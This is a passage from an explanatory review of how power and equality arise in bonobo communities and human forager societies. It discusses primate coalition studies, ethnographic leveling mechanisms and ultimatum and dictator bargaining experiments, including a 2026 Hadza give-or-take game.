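One explanation for female bonobos' power starts from the fact that, in many species, an animal that has just lost a fight is more likely to lose the next one. If a group has many males, they fight one another often, and some lose so many times that they start yielding to females as well. Computer simulations produce this pattern, and studies of vervet monkeys, capuchins and some other mammals have found it. The explanation predicts that female bonobos will have more power where males make up a larger share of the community. Surbeck and colleagues found no relationship between that share, which ranged from 24 to 57 percent across the 30 community-years, and females' success in conflicts.

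A second explanation for female bonobos' power is their control over reproduction. Their sexual swellings last a long time and are a poor guide to ovulation, so a male can't easily tell when to guard a female. Several females also often have full swellings at once. A male may therefore do better by staying on good terms with females than by threatening them. If this explains the differences between communities, females should have more power where their swellings overlap more. Two or more females had full swellings on 5 to 73 percent of observation days in a year, but this variation made no detectable difference to female power.

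The remaining explanation is that females gain power by forming coalitions. They aimed 85 percent of their coalitions at males. The average frequency ranged from one coalition every 11 observation days in the Kokoalongo community to one every 204 in Fekako. In communities and years with more coalitions, females won more conflicts with males and ranked higher.

The strength of this result depends on the analysis. When Surbeck and colleagues assumed that coalitions had the same effect in every community, the link was significant for both conflicts won (p < 0.001) and rank (p = 0.036). When they let the effect differ between communities, both links narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059 and p = 0.083). For rank, a model with coalitions and swellings was also not significantly better than one with neither. The coalition explanation has more support than the other two, but the evidence for it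 is not overwhelming.

Fifteen community-years also contain less information than fifteen separate communities would, because many of the same animals appear in successive years. Two of the five communities contributed only two years each. With so few communities, some other difference between them could produce the pattern. In Kokoalongo, where coalitions were most frequent, no adult male had a mother living in the community. Bonobo mothers help their sons, so the absence of mothers might have weakened the males there regardless of what other females did.

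A correlation also doesn't show whether female coalitions or female dominance came first. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, an earlier study of self-reinforcing wins, points out that females who already dominate males may find it easier to join coalitions against them. Researchers could test the order by following communities for longer and checking whether coalitions become more common before or after females rise in rank.

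Unreliable swellings can't explain why some bonobo communities differ from others, because all female bonobos have them. The reproductive explanation could still help account for why bonobos differ from chimpanzees, whose swellings are a better guide to ovulation. Surbeck and colleagues consider this possible, and an earlier study found that a female was more likely to win against a male when her own swelling was full.

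### Winning without help

Bonobo coalitions are infrequent and small, averaging 2.4 members in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*. Most do little physical damage. Of 57 coalitions against males in two of the communities Surbeck studied, at most two caused injuries. According to Kyoto University's *"Big mama" bonobos help younger females stand up for themselves* (2016), females at Wamba, another field site, formed coalitions only against males during four years of observation. They mostly did so after a male had been aggressive toward a female.

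A few attacks are much worse. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues, 2025) describes one at LuiKotale in which females mutilated an adult male while most of the group was present. Bystanders, including close maternal relatives, did not help him. Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet* reports that five females attacked for about half an hour and that the male, Hugo, lost several toes and part of an ear. Two days earlier, the lead researcher had seen him try to grab an attacker's infant, which may have provoked the attack. Hugo disappeared afterward. The lead researcher is sure he died, but the primatologist Nahoko Tokuyama, who was not involved in the study, notes that males sometimes return after months alone.

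Pashchevskaya and colleagues also note that female bonobos confront males without support, which is unusual among primates. If female power comes from coalitions, a male may yield to one smaller female because he expects others to join her. A rare attack could then influence many encounters in which nobody attacks.

Spotted hyenas provide the best evidence that expected support can work this way. Leibniz-IZW's *The power of social support* reports that researchers in Tanzania analyzed 4,133 conflicts among 748 hyenas from eight clans. They used kinship and past behavior to predict which of two opponents each clan member would support. The hyena with more potential supporters won almost every time, regardless of sex or body mass, and usually without other hyenas stepping in. Females mostly dominate males because males tend to move to new clans, where they have no relatives. In clans where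 many males had stayed in their birth clan, males won almost as often as females.

A 30-year study of three spotted hyena clans in Kenya complicates this explanation. In *Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena*, McCormick, Laubach and colleagues (2022) found that females acting alone made immigrant males submit far more often than immigrant males, even with help, made females submit. Expected support could still play a part, because the study measured only the help that arrived. But males who stayed in their birth clan submitted to aggressors more readily than females did, although they too lived among relatives. Females therefore seem to be more assertive for reasons other than how many allies they have.

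Any effect of expected coalition support on a female bonobo's rank relative to males is still speculative. Earlier studies found no link between that rank and whether particular coalition partners were available to her.

### How unusual bonobos are

Bonobos look less exceptional beside other primates. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from 253 populations of 121 species, including 151 populations with figures on who won conflicts between the sexes. Males won more than 90 percent of these conflicts in only 17 percent of the 151 populations, and females did in 13 percent. In the remaining 70 percent, neither sex won that consistently.

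Power is often unequal between the sexes. In species that live in groups, females won an average of 18 percent of conflicts with males, compared with 92 percent in species that live in pairs. Strict male dominance occurs mainly among great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the closest relatives of humans.

Females tend to have more power where males can't easily control them, as in monogamous species, species that live in trees (where females can escape more easily), and species whose males and females are similar in size. Once males weigh over 50% more than females, power shifts quickly toward males. Females also dominate more often where they compete hard with one another, for example by driving other females out of the group. The results for size and escape fit the power-parity view, although Huchard and colleagues mostly tested one trait at a time, and many of these traits occur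 together.

However, species whose females form coalitions were no more likely to have dominant females than species whose females don't. The study recorded only whether females of a species form coalitions, so it could have missed an effect of how often they do. Huchard and colleagues suggest that bonobo females may have gained power in an unusual way, or that coalitions give females power only in combination with something else, such as control over reproduction.

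Female chimpanzees seem able to form coalitions too. In *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, a study of captive chimpanzees allowed to roam, females joined coalitions about as often as males. In the wild, they do so less often than males. The difference between chimpanzees and bonobos may therefore be partly due to opportunity. Wrangham describes a hypothesis, which nobody has yet found a way to test, that the ancestors of bonobos had no gorillas to compete with and could eat more of the foods that gorillas eat elsewhere. This would have let them live in larger parties, where females could help one another.

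### High status without equality

Barbara Fruth, who worked on the six-community study, says in the Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025) that female bonobos have "high status rather than unchallenged dominance". Their coalitions offset much of the males' advantage in strength, as the power-parity view predicts. But nothing in the evidence suggests that these coalitions make the group as a whole more equal.

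Males in particular remain very unequal. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, one of Surbeck's sites, with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. The bonobos took part in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, or 3.0 times as often counting only acts with physical contact. Most of the bonobos' aggression was between males. Females were the targets in 16 of the 521 acts recorded for bonobos and 211 of the 654 recorded for chimpanzees.

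Male bonobos also fought almost entirely alone. Coalitions accounted for 1 percent of the aggressive acts they started, compared with 13 percent for male chimpanzees. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee has more reason to avoid a fight because his opponent may call in allies, and the result can be fatal. Researchers have confirmed no killings among bonobos. Coalitions may therefore deter attacks among male chimpanzees, even though they don't remove the alpha's position.

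Male bonobos also have steeper hierarchies than male chimpanzees and a more uneven distribution of offspring. At Kokolopori, the two males who most often made physical attacks fathered 80 percent of the offspring of all the males in the study. Powerful females may add to this inequality, since high-ranking mothers can more effectively help their grown sons compete for mates.

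## How foragers keep one another equal: the ethnographic record

Chimpanzees and bonobos use coalitions to rise in a hierarchy or hold their place in it. Boehm's claim that people can use coalitions to prevent a hierarchy altogether rests mainly on ethnography, the written accounts of anthropologists who lived in small societies. He began a major survey of these accounts in 1982 and published the results in 1993, in an article that P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* quotes at length.

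### What Boehm counted

Anthropologists before Boehm mostly attributed equality in small societies to conditions that nobody intended. In 1967, Morton Fried stressed such "leveling mechanisms". For example, people who move often can't carry much, so nobody gets rich. Others added scattered food, changing band membership and gambling. Boehm looked for cases in which followers deliberately restrained a leader or another forceful member of the group. He included gardeners and herders as well as foragers, if they lived in self-governing communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people.

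Boehm applied this rule strictly to the Gebusi, whose killings Knauft documented. The Gebusi execute people they regard as sorcerers, whom they also see as unusually aggressive. But Knauft didn't think the Gebusi were consciously singling out aggressive people, so Boehm classed these killings as witchcraft cases and set them aside.

The survey shows what followers can do to a leader, but not how often they succeed. A search for leveling misses the communities where a bully got his way, and few ethnographers are present for something as rare as an execution. Boehm later acknowledged that his ethnographic evidence was slim.

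### From criticism to killing

The sanctions usually start mild and become harsher if the offender persists. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compares field reports on four African societies that provide many of the clearest examples: the Mbuti of the Ituri rainforest in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the San of southern Africa (who include the !Kung), the Hadza, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania.

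Foragers first try to keep one another equal through criticism. Any Mbuti may stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone, and an offender is especially mortified if the speaker points at him or names him. Among the Ju/'hoansi, a !Kung group, older women are the most likely to begin public criticism, which may make a violent response less likely. When someone acts like a big shot, several people usually have to confront him together.

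Ridicule often begins before anyone has gained power. A Ju/'hoansi hunter is expected to speak quietly about his kill and understate its size. If he isn't modest enough, others belittle him and the meat. This practice is known as "insulting the meat", and Laws cites it as a way to stop prestige from building up. A good hunter may also stop hunting for a while so that other men get the attention. The !Kung also use their word for "chief" as an insult.

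People can also disobey. The Mbuti appoint a man to deal with neighboring villagers, who may take him for a chief. In his own band he is little more than a messenger, and the others don't have to obey him. If he tries to use his role with the villagers to gain power in the band, the others ridicule him and may replace him.

Followers who dislike a leader can desert him. A respected man may be the central figure of a !Kung band, but people come and go so often that he never gains much control over its decisions. The group can also make an offender leave. San bands do this gradually, making him feel unwelcome until he chooses to go. Outright exile is rare, and its victims are not always bullies. After a series of deaths, one Mbuti camp accused a member of witchcraft and drove that person out.

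The last resort is killing. Boehm's cases include a "chief" of the Yaruro, in South America, whose people killed him for making his own deals with outsiders. In Australia, the Iliaura got rid of a man they considered "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" by handing him over to a vengeance party from another group, the Arunta. !Kung communities have executed extremely aggressive men. Boehm notes that a community can easily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or police. Where clans feud, a bully's own clan can kill him without starting a feud, while an outsider who kills him risks revenge from his relatives.

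These cases show that some people in egalitarian societies do try to dominate others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone there simply prefers fairness. The motives of those who stop them are less clear. Standing up to a bully is risky, and everyone benefits if someone else does it, so each person has a reason to stay out. Moral conviction could overcome this reluctance, and Boehm thinks that shared moral rules were essential. But self-interest could also be enough. Thomson and colleagues note that ridicule carries little risk for the critic, and that joining others against a bully may protect a person from becoming his next victim.

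### Weapons and executions

The strongest case that weapons help keep foragers equal comes from the Hadza. Hadza men hunt with bows and poisoned arrows, and the anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked with them, argued that the ease of killing someone by stealth is a powerful leveling mechanism. A man who bullies others has to fear each of them, even if they never form a coalition. The Hadza seldom kill one another, but the possibility makes people careful.

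Strength protects a chimpanzee much better than it protects a human, as the long group attack on Pimu suggests. A small man with a poisoned arrow can kill a large one alone and from hiding. Such weapons make individuals nearly equal in their ability to kill, and any man can make his own from materials that nobody controls.

Weapons help make a society equal when its leader is as vulnerable to them as everyone else. They aren't enough by themselves, since kings have also ruled over armed men. Poisoned arrows would restrain a leader much less if he had guards or could decide who got the poison. They also do more to make men equal to one another than to make women equal to men, because hunting with them is men's work.

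Wrangham thinks planned executions may also have changed human temperament, because they let groups of men remove the members most prone to violent outbursts. If that tendency was partly inherited, many generations of executions would have made humans calmer. He calls this process self-domestication because breeders produce tame animals in a similar way, by selecting the gentlest.

Wrangham's proposal concerns reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult. Planned aggression, which an execution requires, would have survived. So even if Wrangham is right, his proposal doesn't explain why people are fair, since a calm person with nothing to fear might still take more than his share. Executions also reduce aggression only if the victims are more aggressive than average for reasons they can pass on, and a community that kills supposed sorcerers, as the Gebusi did, may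 often choose its victims on other grounds.

### Sharing, moving and deciding

Foragers usually equalize food without punishing anyone. In demand sharing, people loudly ask for food and put social pressure on others to give it. The !Kung call anyone who refuses "far-hearted" and press them to give even when it is a hardship. A !Kung hunter may not even control the meat from his own kill, since the person who lent him the arrow may divide it.

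One explanation for sharing, called tolerated theft, is that each additional portion of food is worth less to the person who has it. The first few kilograms of an antelope matter to the hunter as much as to anyone. He can't eat the last few before they rot, but a hungry neighbor would make a lot of trouble to get them, so giving them up is easier for him than defending them. Under this explanation, hunters would share even if no one cared about fairness, as long as their neighbors were able to make trouble.

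Sharing also insures hunters against days without a kill. Suppose each hunter makes a kill on one day in ten, independently of the others. A man who relied on his own kills would have no fresh meat on 90 percent of days. If ten such hunters shared everything, the camp would have none on about 35 percent of days (0.9 to the tenth power).

The insurance explanation fits some !Kung behavior well. Polly Wiessner, who studied their exchanges, found that they thought anyone who gave more than his share was a fool. But insurance can't easily explain why a reliably better hunter keeps giving away more than he gets back. Kristen Hawkes, another anthropologist, argues that men hunt large animals largely for the status they gain by sharing the meat. A hunter can also benefit when the people he fed look after him when he is ill or injured. Hunters probably have several of these motives at once.

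Demand sharing leaves people some freedom to refuse requests and conceal what they have, which Laws considers part of how sharing societies protect personal autonomy. Concealment is a bigger problem when people live in different camps and can't see what others own. The !Kung partly overcome it through *hxaro*, a network of partners who exchange gifts and visit one another. A visitor can see what the host has and ask for some. A wealthy !Kung is someone with more partners than average, rather than more possessions.

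Woodburn tried to explain what makes this equality possible. In what he called an immediate-return economy, people get food soon after they work for it and eat it without storing much of it. They use tools that anyone of the right sex can learn to make, and they don't need an owner's permission to hunt or gather. In a delayed-return economy, people invest labor in things that pay off later, such as beehives or stored food, and they hold rights over these assets. Men may also hold the right to give their female relatives in marriage. Young people in such a society depend on those who control the assets, as they don't have to in an immediate-return society.

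Woodburn thought that people in an immediate-return economy still had to assert their equality, for example by demanding a share. But the economy made it easy for them to leave. Hadza camps traditionally moved every two to five weeks, and individuals could change camps without losing property or anything else important to them. Leaving also ended quarrels that might otherwise have turned violent.

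When foragers settle, leaving becomes harder. Some !Kung who settled developed centralized leadership and larger differences in wealth, and shared with fewer people. After the Lanoh of Malaysia moved into larger permanent communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased and elders gained more influence over the decisions of younger people. The power-parity view predicts these changes. But settling also lets people store food and brings them closer to markets and governments, so neither case isolates the effect of being less able to leave.

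Mbuti and San groups make joint decisions by talking until they agree. An expert hunter has more influence when the subject is hunting, but not on other subjects, and nobody has to follow his advice. This spreads authority across many people. Because the group has to agree, a few determined people can block a plan, which gives the others a reason to take them seriously.

### Joint domination or personal independence?

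The older ecological explanations could account for much of this without a reverse dominance hierarchy. Boehm answered that none of the automatic mechanisms applies to egalitarian societies in general. Many egalitarian peoples are not foragers, and many are not nomadic. According to the passages P2P Foundation reproduces, the main things they have in common are small local groups and an ideology that opposes bossiness. He therefore attributed egalitarianism to people's intentions.

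That argument is incomplete because different conditions could produce equality in different places, and the shared ideology could be a result of equality rather than its source. The Datoga, cattle herders who live alongside the Hadza, provide some evidence that the economy matters. Thomson and colleagues describe frequent trade and intermarriage between the two peoples, but the Datoga have formal leaders and inherit property, and some men have many more wives than others. Contact with the Hadza has not made them egalitarian. The Datoga also move often, so moving often does not ensure equality when people can take their herds with them.

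The Tsimane of Bolivia support Boehm's side. They grow crops, move less than most foragers and have more opportunity to accumulate goods, but they still make decisions by consensus and penalize people who are stingy or self-important.

A related question is whether equality requires people to act together at all. Thomson and colleagues' comparison is useful here because the four African peoples have no recent common ancestry. They searched an ethnographic database for passages on leadership, wealth, status and social control, found 666 paragraphs, and kept the 543 that concerned at least one of six mechanisms. A second person coded a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed with the first coder in 81.4 percent of cases. The table shows the percentage of each society's paragraphs that mention each mechanism.

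| | Mbuti | Hadza | San | Okiek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between camps | 24 | 48 | 30 | 5 |
| Access to resources and roles | 29 | 21 | 41 | 26 |
| Sharing and transfer | 24 | 30 | 36 | 19 |
| Leadership | 28 | 58 | 53 | 72 |
| Decisions and disputes | 46 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Enforcing norms | 72 | 48 | 45 | 30 |
| Number of paragraphs | 160 | 33 | 307 | 43 |

These percentages measure what ethnographers chose to write about, so they are a rough guide to each mechanism's importance. The figures for the Hadza and Okiek also come from very few paragraphs. The ethnographers' descriptions are more informative. The Okiek are the only delayed-return society of the four. Their family lines own the honey rights to particular tracts of forest, sons inherit hives, and councils of men settle disputes. The Okiek have no chiefs, but they use fewer leveling mechanisms than the other three societies.

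Among the three immediate-return societies, the Mbuti and San come closest to Boehm's account because they make decisions together and jointly shame people who act superior. The Hadza are more individualistic, and Woodburn reported that they had no procedure for making joint decisions. Thomson and colleagues conclude that coalitions suppressed dominance in all three societies, but most of their Hadza evidence concerns leaving and the threat of individual violence, including killing, both of which reduce the need for allies against a bully.

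So "reverse dominance hierarchy" describes some egalitarian societies better than others. The power-parity view can accommodate both patterns.

### Equality without a taste for equality

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden take the emphasis on personal independence further. They argue that researchers should stop defining egalitarian societies by equal outcomes. The seven domains in which they found inequality are connected:

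- embodied capital, such as strength and skill
- social capital, such as allies and exchange partners
- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- material capital and land tenure
- reproduction

The records of African foragers include several kinds of inequality. Some !Kung have more gift partners than others, and a core group within a band nominally owns the waterhole but lets others use it. Only initiated Hadza men may eat the most prized cuts of large animals, which combines inequality of gender and age. San men may have more than one wife. Inequality in one domain can lead to inequality in another, as when a skilled hunter attracts more allies.

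Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden prefer to define egalitarianism by whether most people can secure their own resources, status and autonomy. They list six processes that help people do this: demand sharing, pooling risk, leveling status, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus, and moving. A person can take part in all six out of self-interest. Someone who demands meat wants to eat, and someone who mocks a boastful hunter may be protecting his own standing. The result is relative equality, even if few people aim for it. As further evidence, they point out that people in these societies don't consistently favor equal shares, a pattern also seen in a give-or-take game with the Hadza.

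Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden keep the category of egalitarian societies but change what qualifies a society for it. The Debrief's *New study debunks the myth of truly egalitarian societies in human history* presents their argument as an attack on the idea of such societies, which is accurate only if "truly egalitarian" means equal in every respect.

Their definition makes it easier to ask how relative equality works, but it also builds part of the power-parity view into the word "egalitarian". If a society counts as egalitarian only when most people can look after their own interests, then egalitarian societies depend on this ability by definition. To test whether fair shares depend on it, researchers still have to measure the shares separately from people's ability to resist. The word "most" also allows a society to count as egalitarian while a minority has little autonomy.

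Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) make a similar point in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on the proposal. They accept that self-interest can maintain relative equality, but argue that the six processes are not equally available to everyone. A woman with small children and few relatives elsewhere may be unable to leave a camp, even if nobody forbids it. In a meeting open to all, people may listen mainly to older men with many kin. A well-connected person's requests for food may also be more successful. These disadvantages can combine, so the position of a young mother without kin can't be understood by considering age, sex and kinship separately.

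Meliou and Ramoglou's argument points to a gap in the ethnographic evidence, though they offer no new field data. People in the same society can have different outside options. If the power-parity view is right, those who find it hardest to leave or to gather support should get less, even in a very egalitarian camp. Researchers could check this by recording who actually moves after a quarrel, whose requests succeed and whose opinion prevails.

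### From living foragers to the Pleistocene

Recent foragers show that people can live without rulers for long periods and need little equipment to do so. Since the Mbuti, San and Hadza have no recent common ancestry, their similarities are unlikely to come from one inherited tradition. People who moved often, stored little and had deadly weapons could probably have kept one another equal by similar means in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago.

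The African cases can't show how many people lived that way. Thomson and colleagues began with a worldwide search, which returned 1,280 paragraphs on 73 hunter-gatherer cultures. They coded the first 400 and found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. They then concentrated on Africa, partly because its foragers were among the most consistently egalitarian. Anthropologists had also built much of the theory of egalitarian society on these same four peoples, so it isn't surprising that the theory describes them well.

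The records are also recent. Most of the fieldwork took place between 1950 and 1985, when all four peoples had farmers or herders as neighbors. Those neighbors influenced the foragers' politics, and their influence is hard to separate from what the foragers would have done on their own. The Mbuti go-between, for instance, had a position to abuse only because there were villagers to deal with. Outsiders may have weakened local leaders in some places and created would-be chiefs in others.

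Recent foragers ranged from the egalitarian Hadza to peoples with hereditary ranks, and some accepted chiefs for only part of the year. This variation supports a more conditional claim than Boehm's confident one that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. To find out which arrangements were common in the Pleistocene, archaeologists would have to establish how often people moved, what they stored and how easily they could kill one another.

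## Bargaining experiments with people: fairness from conviction or from fear of refusal

A !Kung hunter who shares meat may believe he should, or he may only want to avoid a quarrel, and an ethnographer watching him can rarely tell which. Experimenters can separate the two motives, typically by giving two strangers some money to divide and varying the weaker one's power to refuse.

### The ultimatum and dictator games

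In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. They divide it that way if the responder accepts, but both get nothing if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

People rarely play this way. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average, and most often exactly half. Responders accept nearly all such offers. They refuse more often as offers get smaller, and accept very few well below 20 percent.

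A selfish proposer may make the same offer as a fair-minded one, so these offers don't show that proposers care about fairness. Suppose responders accept 40 coins out of 100 almost every time but accept 20 only half the time. A proposer who offers 40 then earns nearly 60 on average, while one who offers 20 earns only 40. Real responders refuse low offers often enough that proposers earn the most by offering about 40 to 50 percent.

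In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other, unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, cannot refuse the offer. According to *Economic Harmony* (2017), dictators give away 20 to 25 percent on average, while ultimatum proposers offer about 40 percent. The difference might mean that roughly half of an ultimatum offer comes from generosity and the rest from fear of refusal.

Subtracting dictator game offers from ultimatum game offers is too simple a way to measure fear of refusal, because most dictator games change more than the power to refuse. Güth and Kocher point out that the recipient usually can't even express disagreement. They prefer to compare the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a recipient can turn down her own share and the dictator hears about it but keeps his. In another variant, the responder can refuse but must decide without seeing the offer,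 so a low offer is no more likely to be refused than a high one. Proposers in that game offered less than proposers in the ultimatum game but more than dictators.

What people consider fair also depends on how they got the money. An even split is the natural choice when the experimenter has simply given them the money. When players bought their roles at auction, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and then offered them about a third of the sum to be divided.

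### A formula for inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed what became the standard formula for inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal shares. For two people, it is:

Utility = own share − α × (how far one is behind) − β × (how far one is ahead)

Utility means how much a person likes the outcome. Nobody can be behind and ahead at once, so at least one of the last two terms is always zero. α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, and β measures advantageous inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α. They also assumed that β is less than 1, so that nobody would throw money away just to stop being ahead.

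Suppose a proposer offers 20 coins out of 100 to a responder whose α is 0.5. If she accepts, she is 60 coins behind, and her utility is 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses. The lowest offer she would accept is 25, because 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0.

If the proposer knows this and his own β is 0.3, he offers 25. That leaves him 50 coins ahead, with a utility of 75 − 0.3 × 50 = 60, while an even split would give him only 50. As a dictator he would give nothing, because keeping everything has a utility of 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 70. He would share equally as a dictator only if his β were above 0.5, because each coin he hands over costs him one coin but narrows the gap by two.

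People who dislike being behind (α) have a reason to resist when they are weak, and people who dislike being ahead (β) have a reason to hold back when they are strong. The power-parity view requires only the first motive. If everyone had a high α and a β of zero, people would make reasonable offers in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game.

The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that nearly every dictator gives either nothing or half, but many give something in between. *Economic Harmony*, which proposes a rival theory, describes a three-person game whose results also count against the formula. A proposer divided $15 among himself and two others, one of whom was chosen at random to respond. If she refused, she and the proposer got nothing, but the bystander received a consolation prize of up to $12. According to the formula, a larger prize should have made refusal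 less attractive, because it put the responder further behind the bystander. But the size of the prize had no significant effect, and responders often refused offers that the formula predicted they would accept. They may have been reacting to how the proposer treated them as well as to the final shares.

### Fifteen small societies

Most early players of the ultimatum game were students in rich countries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the game to foragers, herders and small-scale farmers in 15 societies, and published a full account in 2005. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to nearly 60 percent. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made some of the lowest offers, and their responders hardly ever refused. The average across the 15 societies was 40.5 percent, according to *Economic Harmony*, close to the figure for students. Offers therefore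 varied far more among the small societies than between their overall average and that of rich countries.

Henrich's team found higher offers in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. In a second round of experiments, published in 2010, they added the dictator game and a game in which a third person could pay to punish an unfair division. Dictators gave about a quarter among the Hadza and nearly half in rural Missouri. Gifts were larger in populations that bought more of their food and among followers of a world religion. People in larger communities punished more. Henrich and his colleagues concluded that norms of fairness toward strangers had developed along with markets, world religions and large communities.

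If they are right, the fairness students show in these games is partly a product of large societies, not a human universal that is purest among foragers. But markets arrive with schools, cash, wage labor and missionaries, and 15 populations are too few to separate their effects. In at least one of the societies, people more involved in markets did not make higher offers than their neighbors.

Players may also have understood the game differently. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. It suggests that they either disliked inequality even in their own favor or didn't want the debt that comes with a large gift. The second explanation is more plausible. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who accepts 60 coins out of 100 has a utility of 60 − β × 20, where β measures how much they dislike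 getting more than the other player. Refusing gives a utility of zero, so they would refuse only if β were above 3, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed it was below 1.

The Hadza results are the most puzzling, because Hadza camps share food so widely. *What explains Hadza food sharing?* found the Hadza less willing to share in both games than people in complex societies, and less willing in small camps than in large ones. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), the anthropologist Kristopher Smith says that foragers in such games often give about 10 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent for American undergraduates. These numbers are rough, and the undergraduate figure is more typical of ultimatum offers than of dictators' gifts. But the contrast is real, and one possible reason is that the games allowed players only to give.

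### Taking, looking away and going unseen

In 2007 the economist John List tested what happens when dictators can take money as well as give it. He gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, about 35 percent gave, and when they could take all $5, about 10 percent did. Dictators who liked the shares that giving produced could still have chosen them in every version. Many dictators in the first game seem to have given to avoid the meanest option available, which was to give nothing.

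Dictators also give less when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other player. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked dictators in 2007 to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that the other player would get $1 with the first option and $5 with the second, about three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, they didn't know which option was better for the other player, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Someone committed to fair outcomes would have clicked, but more than 40 percent did not, and most of those took the $6.

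Anonymity has a similar effect. *Economic Harmony* cites an experiment in which 70 percent of dictators kept everything when neither the recipient nor the experimenter could learn what a particular dictator had done. The other 30 percent still gave something, which fear of refusal can't explain.

These results are evidence against the strong form of the convergence view, on which people value fair shares in themselves. They don't show that only power matters, since the dictators had full power in every version but behaved very differently from one version to another. Many people apparently want to think of themselves as fair, or to have others think so, and will give up some money for that if the situation makes unfairness obvious.

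### The Hadza give-or-take game

Kristopher Smith and his colleagues designed a game closer to the way the Hadza share food, and published the results in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. Demand sharing usually begins with the person who has less, so the game let players take as well as give.

According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, the team ran the game with 117 Hadza adults at 11 camps in 2019. Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, gives the number of camps as nine and describes the procedure in more detail. Each participant met the researchers in private, away from the main camp. The researchers laid out a photograph of the participant and, face down, one of another member of the camp, so the participant knew the other person was a campmate but not which one.

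The researchers put eight tokens on one photograph and four on the other, and a coin flip decided which person started with more. The participant could then move any number of tokens in either direction. Each token was later worth a dried banana chip, a food the Hadza enjoy. Moving two tokens from the larger pile to the smaller one would have given each person six.

| | Started ahead (8 to 4) | Started behind (4 to 8) |
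|---|---|---|
| Needed for equality | Give 2 | Take 2 |
| What participants did | 40.9% gave, 30% took | 58.8% took |

About 29 percent of the participants who started ahead left the tokens where they were, and nearly a third increased their lead. Those who started behind often took more than they needed for equality. The most common decision overall was to take everything, which happened more than 21 percent of the time. But few participants were purely selfish, and some gave tokens away even when they had started with fewer.

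Only participants who had started behind brought shares close to the equality of real Hadza food sharing, and they did so by taking. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) quotes Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, comparing this with demand sharing in daily life. A camp can therefore be equal even if most of its members wouldn't share equally when they were ahead.

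The starting position affected participants' choices, even though they divided the same 12 tokens in both versions. Anyone who cared only about the final shares should have chosen the same division each time, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula also predicts this. Participants may have felt entitled to an advantage they already had, or thought it more acceptable to take from someone who had more.

Participants with more exposure to schooling, wage labor and the national Swahili culture were modestly less likely to correct a disadvantage by taking. An earlier experiment by Fowler and colleagues found that Hadza in isolated areas did not value an object more because they owned it, whereas those with more exposure to markets did. Both results suggest that people learn to respect possession through market life, and that those who have less become more likely to accept it. If so, exposure to markets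 would lead people to give more in laboratory games but weaken the demands that keep a camp equal.

The game fits the power-parity view's account of camp life but doesn't test the view directly. Nobody could object, retaliate or gossip, so every participant had a dictator's power. The experiment shows what many Hadza do without social pressure, but not how much pressure it would take to change their behavior. The food may also matter, since banana chips may not count as food that people must share. Stibbard-Hawkes says the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain.

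Learned norms could also produce the equality seen in camps. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes experiments in which Hadza put honey-filled straws into a common pot. How much people contributed depended on the changing norms of their camp, not on lasting personal generosity. This suggests that how much a Hadza person shares depends largely on the example or demands of the people they live with at the time.

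### Weakening the responder

To test the two views directly, an experimenter has to change one player's power and leave the rest of the game alone. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, did this by adding a number δ between 0 and 1. If the responder refuses, both players receive their proposed shares multiplied by δ. At δ = 0 the game is the ordinary ultimatum game. At δ = 0.9 a refusal costs each player only 10 percent of their share, and at δ = 1 it has no effect, so the proposer is a dictator.

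Offers fell as δ rose, apparently because proposers considered how much a refusal would hurt them. Under the standard theory of selfish players, changing δ shouldn't affect offers, because a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer whenever δ is below 1.

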